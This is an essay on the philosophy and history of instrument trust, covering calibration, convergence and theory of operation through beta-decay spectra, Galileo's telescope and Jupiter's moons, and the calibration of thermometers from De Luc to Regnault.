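# How scientific instruments earn trust: theory of operation, calibration and agreement between instruments, from the telescope to AI models

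## Three grounds for believing an instrument

Scientific instruments detect things too small, distant or faint for the senses, and things the senses do not register at all, such as magnetic fields. Philosophers of science have studied how people come to trust these instruments, and whether they have good reasons to, mostly since the 1980s. Before then, philosophers argued a great deal about how observations bear on theories but seldom asked how an apparatus produces an observation. AI models that forecast the weather or answer scientific questions have made the question of trust current again, because nobody, including their makers, can follow most of the steps between input and output.

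When an instrument shows something that nobody can check directly, its users need another reason to believe it. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Experiment in Physics* (1998), Allan Franklin and Slobodan Perovic treat this as the problem of telling a valid result from an artifact, which is a feature of the output that comes from the instrument or the preparation of the specimen rather than from the object. In one of their examples, experimenters in the 1940s were measuring the infrared spectra of organic molecules and could not always prepare a pure sample. They sometimes had to put the substance in an oil paste, so the spectrum of the oil appeared on top of the one they wanted. Artifacts are dangerous when nobody expects them, but this one did little harm because the experimenters expected it and knew the spectrum of the oil.

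Eran Tal, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, distinguishes an instrument's readings from measurement results. A reading is a state of the instrument, such as the digits on a display. A result is a claim about the object, such as that its mass is 20 ± 1 grams. Inferring a result from a reading requires assumptions, and people have defended those assumptions in roughly three ways: by understanding how the instrument works, by testing it on things they already knew, or by comparing it with other instruments.

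### Theory of operation, calibration and convergence

A theory of operation explains how the processes inside an instrument make its output depend on the thing observed. A steel ruler has a very simple one. Steel expands as it warms, and the ruler's length is L = L₀(1 + αΔT), where L₀ is its length at the temperature for which the maker marked it, ΔT is the change from that temperature and α is about 12 millionths per degree Celsius. A one-metre ruler 20 degrees above that temperature is about 0.24 millimetres too long. Its marks are too far apart, so its readings are slightly too low. Someone who knows the equation can correct them without having tested that ruler on a hot day.

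Calibration means checking or adjusting an instrument against objects or signals whose true value is already known. *The Machine Speaks Falsely* (Allan Franklin, 2010) gives the standard illustration. A spectrometer, which sorts light by wavelength, has to reproduce the Balmer series of hydrogen before anyone should regard it as working. The four visible lines of the series are at about 656, 486, 434 and 410 nanometres, and they fit the formula 1/λ = R(1/2² − 1/n²), with n = 3, 4, 5, 6 and R a constant. If a new spectrometer shows the lines in the right places, its owner has some reason to believe what it shows about an unknown substance. If the lines come out wrong, the owner has good reason to doubt everything else it shows. The check doesn't require knowing how the spectrometer works, or even why hydrogen produces these lines. Johann Balmer found his formula in 1885, and Niels Bohr explained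 it in 1913.

Convergence is agreement about the same object between instruments that work in different ways. Franklin's main case in the same article shows both its force and its limits. In 1911 Lise Meitner, Otto Hahn and Otto von Baeyer studied the electrons that radioactive elements emit in beta decay by bending them in a magnetic field onto a photographic plate. Electrons of equal energy follow the same path and make a single line. The plates showed lines, so the group concluded that each element emits its electrons at one characteristic energy. In 1914 James Chadwick used a similar arrangement but replaced the plate with a Geiger counter and, separately, with an ionization chamber, which measures the electric charge that passing particles set free in a gas. He found a continuous spread of energies with a few lines on top. At first he suspected an error, writing to Ernest Rutherford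 that "there is probably a silly mistake somewhere," but his two detectors gave similar curves.

Chadwick also noticed that he could change the strength of the lines on a plate by developing it differently, and that nobody had yet calibrated the plates' response to electrons of different speeds.

This did not end the dispute. Meitner suggested that the electrons all started with the same energy and lost varying amounts of it on the way out. Such losses would have skewed the results from both the counter and the chamber, because both sat behind the same sort of source and magnet. Agreement counts for most when the instruments have independent errors, meaning that an error in one does not make the same error in the other more likely. Chadwick's detectors met that condition for faults in the detectors themselves, but not for anything that happened to the electrons earlier.

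Chadwick and Charles Ellis answered part of the objection in 1922 by intervention, which means changing the object in a known way and checking whether the output changes as it should. If the spread came from electrons bouncing back off the brass plate that held the source, mounting the source on a thin sheet of silver instead should have removed most of it. The change reduced the continuous part of the spectrum by only 20 percent.

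Ellis and William Wooster settled the matter in 1927. They shut a radioactive source inside a lead calorimeter with walls thick enough to absorb every electron, and measured the heat.

An electron that lost energy inside the source would still have left that energy in the calorimeter as heat. If the electrons were emitted with a spread of energies, the heat per decay should match the average energy on a curve like Chadwick's, which was 390,000 electron volts for the source they used. If the electrons all started with the same energy and lost some later, the heat should come to at least the maximum, 1,050,000. The measurement supported the lower figure. Agreement between two detectors had raised the doubt about the plates, but ruling out energy loss inside the source required an instrument whose response to that loss was well understood.

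### The step from checked cases to unchecked ones

People calibrate an instrument on what they know, such as the lines of hydrogen for a new spectrometer, so that they can use it to learn what they do not know. Calibration therefore always leaves a step from the checked cases to the unchecked one. Extrapolation means relying on an instrument in conditions unlike those in which it was checked. The step may be short, as with a kitchen scale tested at one kilogram and used at 900 grams, or very long.

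A theory of operation can justify trusting an instrument on sources it has not been tested on. Many spectrometers spread light with a grating, a surface ruled with fine parallel grooves. Light that falls straight onto the grating leaves at angles θ given by d sin θ = mλ, where d is the spacing of the grooves, λ is the wavelength and m is a whole number. The equation has no term for the substance that emitted the light, so anyone who accepts it has reason to think that a grating that places hydrogen's lines correctly will do the same for light of similar wavelength from any other source. Rothbart and Slayden (1994), in *The Epistemology of a Spectrometer*, credit the success of such instruments to this kind of reasoning, in which designers apply theoretical insight from familiar physical systems to unknown ones.

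The same equation shows when the hydrogen check would mislead. Silver emits strongly in the ultraviolet at about 328 nanometres. With m = 2, that light leaves the grating at the same angle as red light of 656 nanometres with m = 1, almost exactly where hydrogen's red line falls. A user without a filter or a theory of gratings could report a red line that the sample did not emit. The hydrogen check would not reveal this problem, because hydrogen atoms have no line near 328 nanometres.

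Experimenters who have no known example of what they want to detect can calibrate with a surrogate signal, a known, artificial input that stands in for the real one. The sociologist Harry Collins thinks this kind of calibration cannot be conclusive, because a critic can always dispute whether the surrogate resembles the real signal closely enough. He makes this point about electrostatic pulses in his notes on early gravitational-wave detectors, which Cardiff University hosts.

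A search for free quarks shows why the gap matters in practice. These particles would carry one third or two thirds of the electron's charge. Giacomo Morpurgo's apparatus at first gave a continuous range of charges. After he moved its capacitor plates further apart, he obtained only whole multiples of the electron's charge and reported no evidence of fractional ones. Andrew Pickering, a historian and sociologist of physics, stresses that Morpurgo stopped adjusting the apparatus once its output fitted a theory he was willing to accept. Franklin and Perovic reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that decades of measurements had already supported a basic unit of charge, so the early readings meant the apparatus had failed a check and needed repair.

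They seem right about the repair. But success with whole charges does not by itself show that the apparatus would have detected a third of a charge. That also requires an argument from physics. The force on a charged body in an electric field is proportional to its charge, so a sufficiently sensitive apparatus that distinguishes one unit from two should also distinguish one unit from one and a third.

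When there is little theory to explain how an instrument works, people often rely on its track record, the past rate at which its checkable outputs proved correct. If an instrument passes n independent checks without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n, or one percent after 300 checks. This calculation assumes that the next case comes from the same population as the checked ones, which may not hold when the instrument is used on new kinds of cases. Convergence can help here because a second instrument can examine the same unchecked object, even when the correct answer is unknown. However, it cannot reveal an error that both instruments share.

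### Theory first or trust first

On one view, observation with an instrument is only as good as the theory behind it. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of a 1906 book, held that a physicist always has two versions of an apparatus in mind. One is the object made of glass and metal, and the other is a schematic version made of concepts, which the physicist reasons about. Duhem argued that nobody can adjust an instrument or interpret a reading without theory. A physiologist who uses a thermometer also relies on the physicist's theories, whether or not he thinks about them.

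Duhem concluded that an unexpected reading does not show whether the fault lies in beliefs about the object or in beliefs about the measurement. For example, Otto Wiener had used a photographic plate to refute Franz Neumann's claim about the direction in which polarized light vibrates. The light and dark bands that the claim implied did not appear. But Wiener had also assumed that the darkening of the plate measures the intensity of the light, and that intensity depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré pointed out that one could keep Neumann's claim by giving up the assumption about kinetic energy.

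Paul Feyerabend drew a more sceptical conclusion from the dependence on theory, using Galileo's telescope as his example. In a chapter summary that the blog post *Feyerabend 10* (2018) quotes, he says that the first telescopic observations of the sky were indistinct and contradictory, and that simple tests had refuted the only theory that could have helped to separate illusion from fact. If he is right, early believers in the telescope had much weaker reasons for trusting it than later histories attribute to them.

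By contrast, Dudley Shapere's *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982) treats observation's dependence on theory as an achievement, because each advance in physics lets people observe more. Physicists say that they observe the core of the sun by catching neutrinos, particles that escape from it almost unhindered. That claim relies on theories of how the sun produces neutrinos, how neutrinos travel and how the detector catches them. Shapere wrote that what counts as observation "is a function of the current state of physical knowledge" (quoted in Pessoa, *A Causal-Pluralist Metatheory of Observation*, 2019).

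The rival view is that trust can come before theory. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, Ian Hacking grants that one needs theory to make a microscope but denies that one needs it to use one. Most biologists know little optics and still learn, by practice, to tell artifacts from structure. Hacking also reports a case he heard from the philosopher Heinz Post, in which scientists first took a field emission microscope's images of large molecules for something like shadows. They later reversed the theory and explained the images by diffraction, but continued to believe them. Hacking attributes this confidence mainly to handling the specimen and to agreement between different kinds of instruments, though he allows that understanding the physics plays a small part.

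The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Feyerabend (1993), in *Against Method*, even called Hacking's book "pathbreaking". A biologist who knows no optics is not a counterexample to Duhem, because Duhem's physiologist borrows his theory from the physicists. Post's case is harder for Duhem's side, because the borrowed theory was wrong and the belief outlasted it. Hacking's appeal to unlike instruments also needs some theory. Franklin and Perovic concede that calling two microscopes different requires a theory of light and of microscopes, though they think his argument still holds. The beta-decay dispute suggests that one needs enough theory to know which parts two instruments have in common, which may be much less than a full account of either.

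### Four questions for each case

How much theory trust requires is partly a historical matter, and four questions make the cases comparable, from Galileo's telescope to present-day AI models.

1. What did people know of the instrument's workings when they began to believe it?
2. What had they checked it against, and how far did the new use lie from those checks?
3. What agreed with it, and could the agreeing instruments have shared an error?
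4. Did the belief survive?

The wording of the first question matters because a theory that arrived fifty years later cannot have been anyone's reason for belief at the time. The fourth question also needs care, because a belief's survival is evidence that it was true, but much weaker evidence that people had good grounds for it when they formed it. People can be right by luck, or wrong despite having real evidence, as Meitner's group had in the lines on its plates.

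## Galileo's telescope, 1609 to 1611

People had to decide whether to trust what they saw through the telescope before anyone had published an explanation of how it worked. Dutch lens makers had paired spectacle lenses to make spyglasses that magnified about three times, and several applied for a patent in October 1608. Galileo Galilei, a professor of mathematics at Padua, heard of the device in the summer of 1609 and began to build stronger ones. In January 1610 he saw four points of light near Jupiter that nobody had reported before, and in March he announced in print that they were moons. By the end of the year astronomers commonly accepted the claim.

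### From nine times to twenty-one times

On 21 August 1609 Galileo showed a telescope to a group of distinguished Venetians on the tower of St Mark's. One of them, Antonio Priuli, described it in a report quoted in *Galileo's knowledge of optics and the functioning of the telescope* (Zik and Hon, 2013). The tube was about 60 centimetres long and 4.2 centimetres wide, with a convex lens and a concave lens, and it magnified nine times. The group could make out Chioggia, a town some 25 kilometres away. Zik and Hon say in this paper that Galileo had reached a magnification of 21 times by the beginning of January 1610, but their revised version puts this at the end of November 1609.

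The convex lens, called the objective, faces the thing observed. Light from a distant point arrives as nearly parallel rays, and the objective bends them toward a point a distance F behind it, where F is its focal length. Two stars separated by a small angle α would therefore form images a distance Fα apart. The concave lens, called the eyepiece, has focal length f and sits that distance in front of where the images would form. It spreads each beam until the rays are parallel again, so that a relaxed eye can focus them. The angle between the two beams is now Fα/f instead of α, so the magnification is F/f. The distance between the lenses is F − f.

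Priuli's figures are enough to work out the focal lengths of the two lenses. If the objective's focal length, F, is nine times the eyepiece's, f, and F − f is 600 millimetres, then f is 75 millimetres and F is 675. Zik and Hon, who modelled the telescope with optical software, get 73 and 663. To magnify 21 times with an eyepiece of 48 millimetres, Galileo would have needed an objective with a focal length of about a metre.

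Magnification enlarges the faults of the lenses as well as the object. Galileo's objective lenses were most irregular near the rim, so he covered the outer part with a ring and used only the middle. He left this out of his book. According to the historian Mario Biagioli's *Replication or Monopoly*, Galileo wrote almost nothing there about how to make a suitable telescope, but he told readers that it had to magnify at least 20 times and explained how to measure the magnification. Readers were to fix two circles to a wall, one with 20 times the diameter of the other, and view the small one through the telescope while looking at the large one with the other eye. If the circles looked the same size, the telescope magnified 20 times.

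### From earth to the heavens

The circles and the view of Chioggia both calibrated the telescope against things on earth. Anyone who doubted what it showed of a distant town could go there to check, but nobody could do the same for Jupiter.

An early telescope could be reliable for viewing the town of Chioggia but not Jupiter, even if light from both obeyed the same laws. These telescopes produced double images, coloured fringes and blurring, especially towards the edge of the view. In daylight, an observer could easily overlook a coloured edge or a stray glint because the town's large, familiar shapes filled the view. A planet at night is a small bright spot on a black background, where a glint can look like a star.

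Many philosophers doubted that the same laws held in the heavens and on earth. In Aristotle's physics, the heavens consist of a substance found nowhere on earth, and similar appearances in the two regions need not have similar causes. A philosopher who accepted this had little reason to think that a telescope that showed distant towers accurately would also show the stars accurately.

The Moon offered a partial check, because people can see its large dark spots without a telescope, and the telescope showed the same spots in the same places. It also showed bright points in the unlit part of the Moon that grew and joined the lit part within two or three hours. Galileo took them for mountain peaks catching the sunlight. Christoph Clavius, the senior mathematician at the Jesuits' college in Rome, had come to trust the image but did not accept Galileo's explanation. He agreed that the Moon looked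 uneven but thought it more likely that some parts of it were denser than others. The Moon gave no direct check on what the telescope showed of objects that nobody had ever seen with the naked eye.

Martin Horky made the objection after trying the instrument himself. Galileo demonstrated his telescope in Bologna on the nights of 24 and 25 April 1610 to a group that included Horky and his employer, the astronomer Giovanni Magini. Horky then wrote to Johannes Kepler, the imperial mathematician in Prague, that the telescope worked wonderfully on earthly objects but poorly on the sky. He said that fixed stars appeared double, and Biagioli thinks he was probably right. The Istituto e Museo di Storia della Scienza reports in *Martin Horky* that both Horky and Magini attributed Jupiter's moons to an optical illusion.

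Horky's letter didn't mention that he had seen two tiny spots near Jupiter on the first night and four on the second. He reported them in a pamphlet a few weeks later, and Galileo's log gives the same arrangements for both nights. Horky drew a different conclusion from what they saw. The match doesn't prove him wrong, because both men used the same telescope, and a fault in its lenses could have produced the same spots for both.

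### Moons that keep time

Galileo himself had needed several nights to recognise the moons. On 7 January 1610 he saw three small stars in a line with Jupiter, two to the east and one to the west, and took them for fixed stars. The next night all three were to the west. He supposed that Jupiter had moved past them, although his tables showed it moving the other way. On 10 January he could see only two, both to the east, and he guessed that the third was behind the planet. On the 11th he still saw two to the east, but they were farther from Jupiter and no longer equal in size. He concluded that the stars themselves were moving, and on the 13th he saw a fourth.

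Galileo kept observing until 2 March. In *The Sidereal Messenger* he published more than sixty arrangements of Jupiter's moons from 44 almost consecutive nights, which take up about 40 percent of the book. Its title page describes the moons by their different distances from Jupiter and different periods. Biagioli argues that the sequence was Galileo's real evidence. The bright dots a person saw in a few minutes could easily have come from the lenses, but a person who looked for several weeks saw them move in a regular way.

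In 1611 the Roman mathematician Luca Valerio explained why the changing pattern of spots near Jupiter was evidence against a defect in the lenses. A defect is fixed in the glass, so it should have the same effect whenever someone points the same telescope at the same planet in the same way. It cannot put three spots to the west on one night and a quite different pattern on another.

Valerio's argument does not cover every fault. A tube can sag, an observer can hold his eye a little to one side, and a reflection can shift as the planet drifts across the view. But these changes depend on how someone handles the telescope, so they do not explain why the spots stay on one line through Jupiter, or why an observer in another city sees the same arrangement on the same night.

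In a letter to Kepler, which Famous Trials reproduces in *August 19, 1610*, Galileo mentions a man in Venice who had seen Jupiter's moons several times but denied that they were planets because they always appeared with Jupiter. A reflection of Jupiter inside the telescope would also always appear with it. But similar spots should then appear beside any other planet of similar brightness, and they did not. Galileo later promised 10,000 scudi to anyone who could build a telescope that showed satellites around one planet but not around others.

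The confirmations came slowly, partly because Jupiter was too close to the Sun to observe in the summer of 1610. Galileo did little to speed them up. He sent telescopes to princes and cardinals but not to other astronomers, and Biagioli argues that he feared the astronomers would make the next discoveries before him.

Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant, saw Jupiter's moons in May with a telescope he had made himself. Kepler asked Galileo for an instrument and did not get one, but he observed the moons from 30 August to 9 September with a telescope that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne. Thomas Harriot in England saw them in October, and two observers in France saw them in November.

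The Roman Jesuits were the most cautious. They saw the spots near Jupiter on several nights from 22 November, but Clavius wrote that they were still not sure whether the spots were planets. The Jesuits recorded the positions daily from 28 November, and on 17 December Clavius told Galileo that the spots were planets ("wandering stars"), since they changed position relative to Jupiter.

The weight of this agreement depends on what the instruments had in common. Kepler used one of Galileo's telescopes, so his result could not rule out a fault in Galileo's lenses, but Santini's could. The Jesuits were only partly independent of Santini, because they used some of his telescopes as well as some that Paolo Lembo, one of their own members, had built in Rome. All these observers used telescopes, so if pairs of lenses as such produced moving spots around Jupiter, every one of them would have seen the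 spots. In 1610 no other kind of instrument could check the observations, so the regular motion of the spots had to serve as the check instead.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Franklin uses Jupiter's moons as an example of a result that is itself evidence of its validity. He grants that a primitive telescope might produce spurious spots, but finds it extremely implausible that such spots would appear to undergo eclipses, and even less plausible that they would obey Kepler's third law. Under that law, R³/T² is the same for every body orbiting the same centre, where R is the size of the orbit and T is the time it takes. Jupiter's outermost large moon, Callisto, orbits at 4.46 times the distance of the innermost, Io, and takes 9.43 times as long. The cube of 4.46 and the square of 9.43 are both about 89, as the law requires.

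Nobody could have made the argument from Kepler's third law in 1610, because Kepler published the law in 1619 and Galileo first published a full set of periods in 1612. In early 1610 Galileo had a period only for the outermost moon, which he put at about fifteen days and later corrected to more than sixteen. Observers that year had a weaker argument, based on spots that moved back and forth along a line and sometimes disappeared near the planet. It persuaded the Jesuits, who had no stake in Galileo's success. The third law later showed that they had been right.

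### How much optics did anyone need?

Historians disagree about how well Galileo understood his telescope. The received view, as Zik and Hon call it, is that he needed no theory of it. Spectacle makers thought that the convex lens magnified and the concave lens only sharpened the picture. Galileo would have tried various convex lenses with a standard concave one, found that those with longer focal lengths magnified more, and then had lenses made to a higher quality than spectacles required.

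Zik and Hon object that this recipe gives a much longer telescope than the one Galileo built. The strongest concave lens in ordinary spectacles had a focal length of about 20 centimetres. To magnify nine times with it, Galileo would have needed an objective with a focal length of 180 centimetres and a tube 160 centimetres long, but the telescope Priuli saw was about 60 centimetres long. Galileo must have combined a fairly ordinary objective with an eyepiece far stronger than any in the spectacle trade. Zik and Hon conclude that he had worked out a new optics for systems of lenses and kept it to himself.

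The arithmetic counts heavily against the recipe, but it is less clear that it counts against trial and error. Zik and Hon consider the possibility that Galileo kept trying stronger eyepieces, and ask what would have kept him confident that one of them would work. His results with ordinary lenses could have kept him confident. With an objective of 660 millimetres focal length, concave lenses of 500, 300 and 200 millimetres magnify 1.3, 2.2 and 3.3 times. Anyone who swapped them would have noticed that the stronger ones gave a larger image, and would have had a reason to order one stronger still.

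Santini's case is another difficulty for their view. He had no particular background in optics or instrument making, yet within two months of the book's publication he built a telescope that showed Jupiter's moons. Lembo had never made an optical instrument before either. It seems that a person could either reach 20 times magnification without much theory or pick up the necessary theory easily.

Other people could not have believed Galileo because of any knowledge he had of how the telescope worked, since he never published the book he promised on the subject and no manuscript of it survives. Kepler is a partial exception, because he had already published a treatise on optics. He endorsed Galileo's report of Jupiter's moons in April 1610 without having seen them, and in August he told Galileo that he understood why his own 20-power telescope gave a dim and blurred image.

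The theory of how the telescope worked came just after the dispute had ended. Kepler's *Dioptrice*, which Søren Larsen translated into English in 2025, came out in 1611. Its dedication, dated 1 January, two weeks after Clavius's letter, is to the Elector of Cologne, whose telescope Kepler had used. Kepler wrote there that the telescope had been invented chiefly by chance but that reasoning must govern the work of perfecting it, and he set out to derive the effects of combined lenses by geometry. Radboud University Press, in *Book Release Dioptrice*, calls the book the first to explain how lenses could be combined to magnify distant objects. It also introduced the Keplerian telescope, which has a convex eyepiece and gives a wider view with the image upside down.

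Kepler did this without knowing the law of refraction, and *Kepler and the Telescope* examines how he managed without it. He used the rule that glass bends a ray by about a third of the angle at which the ray strikes it, for angles up to about 30 degrees. Ordinary glass bends a ray striking at 30 degrees by 10.5 degrees, and Kepler's rule gives 10. The rule is even closer at the smaller angles that matter in a telescope. His inexact theory was therefore good enough to explain the instrument and improve its design.

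Kepler's theory also answered the objection that a telescope reliable on Earth might not be reliable for the heavens, and did so better than any number of observations of distant towers could. It explained the eye and the telescope by the same principles, since both form images by refraction. Someone who doubted that glass bends starlight as it bends lamplight would have to explain why the eye, which also bends starlight, could be trusted to observe the stars.

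### Propaganda, and the sizes of Venus and Mars

Feyerabend thought that Galileo had won by means other than evidence. As Biagioli summarises him, Galileo's observations could not convince people without "propaganda" and hypotheses made up for the purpose, and they became unproblematic only after people learned a new way to interpret what they saw. One of Feyerabend's examples is the apparent size of Venus and Mars. If Copernicus was right that the Earth and the planets circle the Sun, both should look much larger when they are near us than when they are far away. They hardly change in size to the naked eye, but they do through the telescope. Feyerabend complained that Galileo used a doubtful instrument to support a doubtful theory, and the theory to support the instrument.

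The philosopher Alan Chalmers has replied that Galileo had good reasons to prefer the telescope here that did not depend on Copernicus. The geometry supports this. In Copernicus's system, Venus circles the Sun at 0.72 of the Earth's distance, so its distance from us varies from 0.28 to 1.72 in the same units, a factor of about six. In Ptolemy's older system, the Earth is at rest and Venus moves on a small circle whose centre moves around the Earth on a larger one. To match the observed path of Venus across the sky, the small circle's radius must be about 0.72 times the large one's, which gives the same factor of six. For Mars, both systems give a factor of about five. A follower of Ptolemy therefore had the same problem with naked-eye observations as a Copernican, and the same reason to welcome a telescope that removed it.

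The history of the moons also fits badly with Feyerabend's account. The Jesuits were not Copernicans, and they changed their minds after two weeks of daily observation. Michalska (2012), in *Nauka — dyskurs czy propaganda*, sympathises with Feyerabend's defence of scientific pluralism but thinks he went too far in calling Galileo's campaign propaganda. Galileo's gifts to princes and cardinals were, however, partly a campaign for patronage. Feyerabend does seem right about the spring of 1610, when Horky had two nights with one telescope, saw stars that appeared double and had no theory for judging which spots were real. By December, sceptics had much weaker grounds for doubt.

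### Stars with false discs

People came to trust the telescope even though it gave a false picture of the stars. In January 1610 Galileo wrote that planets looked like small full moons through it, while fixed stars shimmered too much to show a shape. He later measured the stars' sizes. According to Graney and Sipes (2008), in *Regarding the Potential Impact of Double Star Observations*, he believed that stars were distant suns and that a star's size in the telescope directly indicated its distance, so the fainter stars, which looked smaller, were farther away.

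The discs were artifacts of diffraction, the slight spreading of light as it passes through an opening. Physicists worked out only in the nineteenth century how diffraction affects the image of a star. A point of light becomes a disc with an angular diameter of about 2.44λ/D, where λ is the wavelength and D the width of the opening. Zik and Hon's figures for a surviving telescope that magnifies 14 times imply an opening of about 26 millimetres. In green light, that opening produces a disc about 11 arcseconds across, measured to its dark edge (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The real discs of stars in the night sky are all less than a tenth of an arcsecond wide. The false disc fades towards its edge, so less of it was visible for faint stars, and they looked smaller.

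The error gave anyone who trusted the discs a reason to doubt that the Earth moves. The Sun appears about 1,900 arcseconds wide, so a star of the same size that appears 5 arcseconds wide should be about 380 times as far away. At that distance, the Earth's yearly motion would shift the star's position by about 9 arcminutes to either side, which astronomers could have measured without a telescope. They found no such shift.

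None of the checks that had supported the moons would have shown that the discs were false. The discs appeared night after night, and other people's telescopes showed them too, because the opening of any telescope produces them. An observer with very good lenses might have detected the error by changing the ring over the objective and comparing the results, since a false disc shrinks as the opening gets wider, while a real one would stay the same size.

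## Thermometers checked without a theory of heat

Galileo's visitors could check the telescope's view of Chioggia by going there, but the makers of the first thermometers could not check a reading so directly. A person can feel whether a bath is hot or cold, but not whether it is at 50 degrees or 52. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang asks how anyone could calibrate an accurate thermometer without an earlier one to calibrate it against.

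### The circle

A mercury thermometer shows the height of a column of mercury, and its user needs a rule for turning heights into temperatures. The usual rule starts from two fixed points, such as melting ice and boiling water, each of which always occurs at the same temperature. The maker marks the column at each point and divides the distance between the marks into 100 equal degrees. This assumes that mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. Testing that assumption would require heating mercury by known numbers of degrees, which takes an already tested thermometer.

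Chang calls this the problem of nomic (law-related) measurement. People infer a quantity X that they cannot observe directly from an observable quantity Y, using a law X = f(Y). But finding f by experiment would require values of X as well as Y. This difficulty is related to the regress that Harry Collins describes in the search for gravitational waves.

Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers agree at 0 and 100 but differ widely in between, where at most one of them can be right. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer reads 26, according to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book.

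### Boiling points that moved

Getting thermometers to agree was hard even at the fixed points. A thermometer from the 1750s by George Adams, instrument maker to George III, marks two boiling points. Water "begins to boyle" at about 204 degrees Fahrenheit and "boyles vehemently" at 212. The idea came from Isaac Newton, as Chang explains in *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (2007), so Adams was not being careless.

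In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee of seven to resolve disagreements between thermometers. Even the best makers' instruments differed by two or three degrees Fahrenheit at the boiling point of water, according to the University of Cambridge's *Royal Society committee on thermometry*. One cause was that water boils at a lower temperature when the air pressure is lower, so the committee specified a standard pressure. Another was that the mercury in the stem could be cooler than the mercury in the bulb, so the committee had makers heat the whole column.

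One member, the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc, knew of a worse problem. To study boiling without the bubbles that come from dissolved air, he had spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water. *De Luc's work on boiling*, from the University of Cambridge, reports that this water reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before it exploded into steam. In the 1810s Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that ordinary water boiled at 101.2°C in glass and 100°C in metal. Chang repeated such experiments in 2004 and 2007 and easily found differences of three degrees between vessels.

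As Chang points out, people used thermometers calibrated on the assumption that water always boils at 100°C to discover that it does not. This worked because water with some air in it, in a slightly rough vessel, boils at nearly the same temperature each time. A thermometer marked under those conditions can show that water without air gets hotter before it boils. People can find such conditions without a numbered scale, by checking that the liquid in a tube keeps returning to the same height.

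The committee's main recommendation was to hang the thermometer in the steam rather than in the water. Its chairman, Henry Cavendish, had a theory of why steam should have a steadier temperature. De Luc did not accept the theory, but he proposed going ahead with tests "without dwelling on causes", and the results supported using steam. François Marcet supplied stronger evidence in 1842. When he heated water to more than 105°C, the steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100.

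However, the steam point had been reliable partly because the air in every laboratory was dusty. The University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?* describes how John Aitken, a Scottish meteorologist, found around 1880 that steam can cool well below its usual condensing temperature if the air contains no dust. A calibration can be no better than its reference values, and a test for language models has the same problem when its answer key contains mistakes.

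### De Luc's mixtures

Fixed points determine only two readings on a thermometer. De Luc tried to check the readings between them by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions. If a weight m₁ of water at temperature t₁ mixes with a weight m₂ at t₂ and no heat escapes, the mixture should be at (m₁t₁ + m₂t₂)/(m₁ + m₂). Equal weights of water at the freezing and boiling points should therefore end up halfway between them. In 1772 De Luc published a table comparing these calculated temperatures with thermometer readings, on a scale with 80 degrees between melting ice and boiling water. When the calculated temperature was 40, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. He concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

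The formula holds only if the specific heat of water is constant, so that warming water from 10 to 11 degrees takes as much heat as warming it from 70 to 71. De Luc assumed this, contrary to the leading theories of heat, most of which treated heat as a fluid called caloric. John Dalton used one version of caloric theory to argue that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, while René-Just Haüy used another to argue that they were cooler. If Haüy was right, mercury's reading of 38.6 might have been exactly correct. Measuring the specific heat of water at different temperatures would have settled the dispute, but that measurement also requires a thermometer.

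De Luc's assumption was nearly correct, though he could not defend it. The specific heat of water varies by only about one percent between 0 and 100°C, and equal weights of water mixed at those two temperatures would settle within a tenth of a degree of 50°C. His mercury reading corresponds to about 48°C. A decent mercury thermometer has a smaller error than that at this temperature, so the mixtures had probably lost some heat, which his theory did not reveal.

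In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to use the theory of caloric to work out which thermometer was right. He took the pressure P of a gas to be proportional to ρ²c², where ρ is its density and c the free caloric in each molecule, and its temperature T to be proportional to ρc². P is then proportional to ρT, so the pressure of a fixed amount of gas in a rigid container should rise evenly with temperature. Physicists still accept this as an approximation for real gases, though they gave up caloric in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1821 the argument could persuade only those who already accepted Laplace's assumptions about how caloric behaves.

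### Regnault's test

Henri Victor Regnault was measuring the properties of steam for the French government, which wanted better data on steam engines, and he needed a thermometer that was reliable well above 100°C. In work published in 1847, he stopped trying to prove that any substance expands evenly and looked for a weaker condition that he could check. If a type of thermometer measures temperature, all thermometers of that type must at least give the same reading in the same circumstances. Chang calls this condition comparability. The procedure for checking it has four steps.

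1. Take one type of thermometer, such as mercury in glass.
2. Build several examples that differ in some respect that should not matter, such as the kind of glass.
3. Set them all by the same two fixed points, so that they agree at 0 and 100.
4. Put them together at many other temperatures and compare the readings.

If the readings differ by more than experimental error, that type of thermometer fails the test. The test assumes only that a body has just one temperature at a time, which Chang calls the principle of single value. He thinks that neither logic nor experience can prove this principle, but that we could not accept something as a real physical property if it violated it.

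Mercury thermometers failed the test. The readings below are in degrees Celsius and come from Chang's book, as given by NYU. The top row shows what an air thermometer read at the same time.

| Container of the mercury | Air: 150 | Air: 200 | Air: 250 | Air: 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | 150.40 | 201.25 | 253.00 | 360.50 |
| Ordinary glass | 149.80 | 199.70 | 250.05 | 354.00 |
| Green glass | 150.30 | 200.80 | 251.85 | – |
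| Swedish glass | 150.15 | 200.50 | 251.44 | – |

In the last column, the crystal thermometer read 360.50 and the ordinary glass one read 354.00, a difference of 6.5 degrees. Whatever the true temperature was, at least one of them must have been wrong by 3.25 degrees or more. This follows from the two mercury readings alone, without the air thermometer in the top row.

The textbook chapter *Standard Scale of Temperatures* attributes the disagreement between thermometers to the glass. A mercury thermometer shows how much more the mercury expands than its container does. Mercury expands by about 18 parts in 100,000 per degree and glass by two or three, so differences between glasses noticeably affect the reading. Air at constant pressure expands about 20 times as much as mercury, so the glass affects an air thermometer far less.

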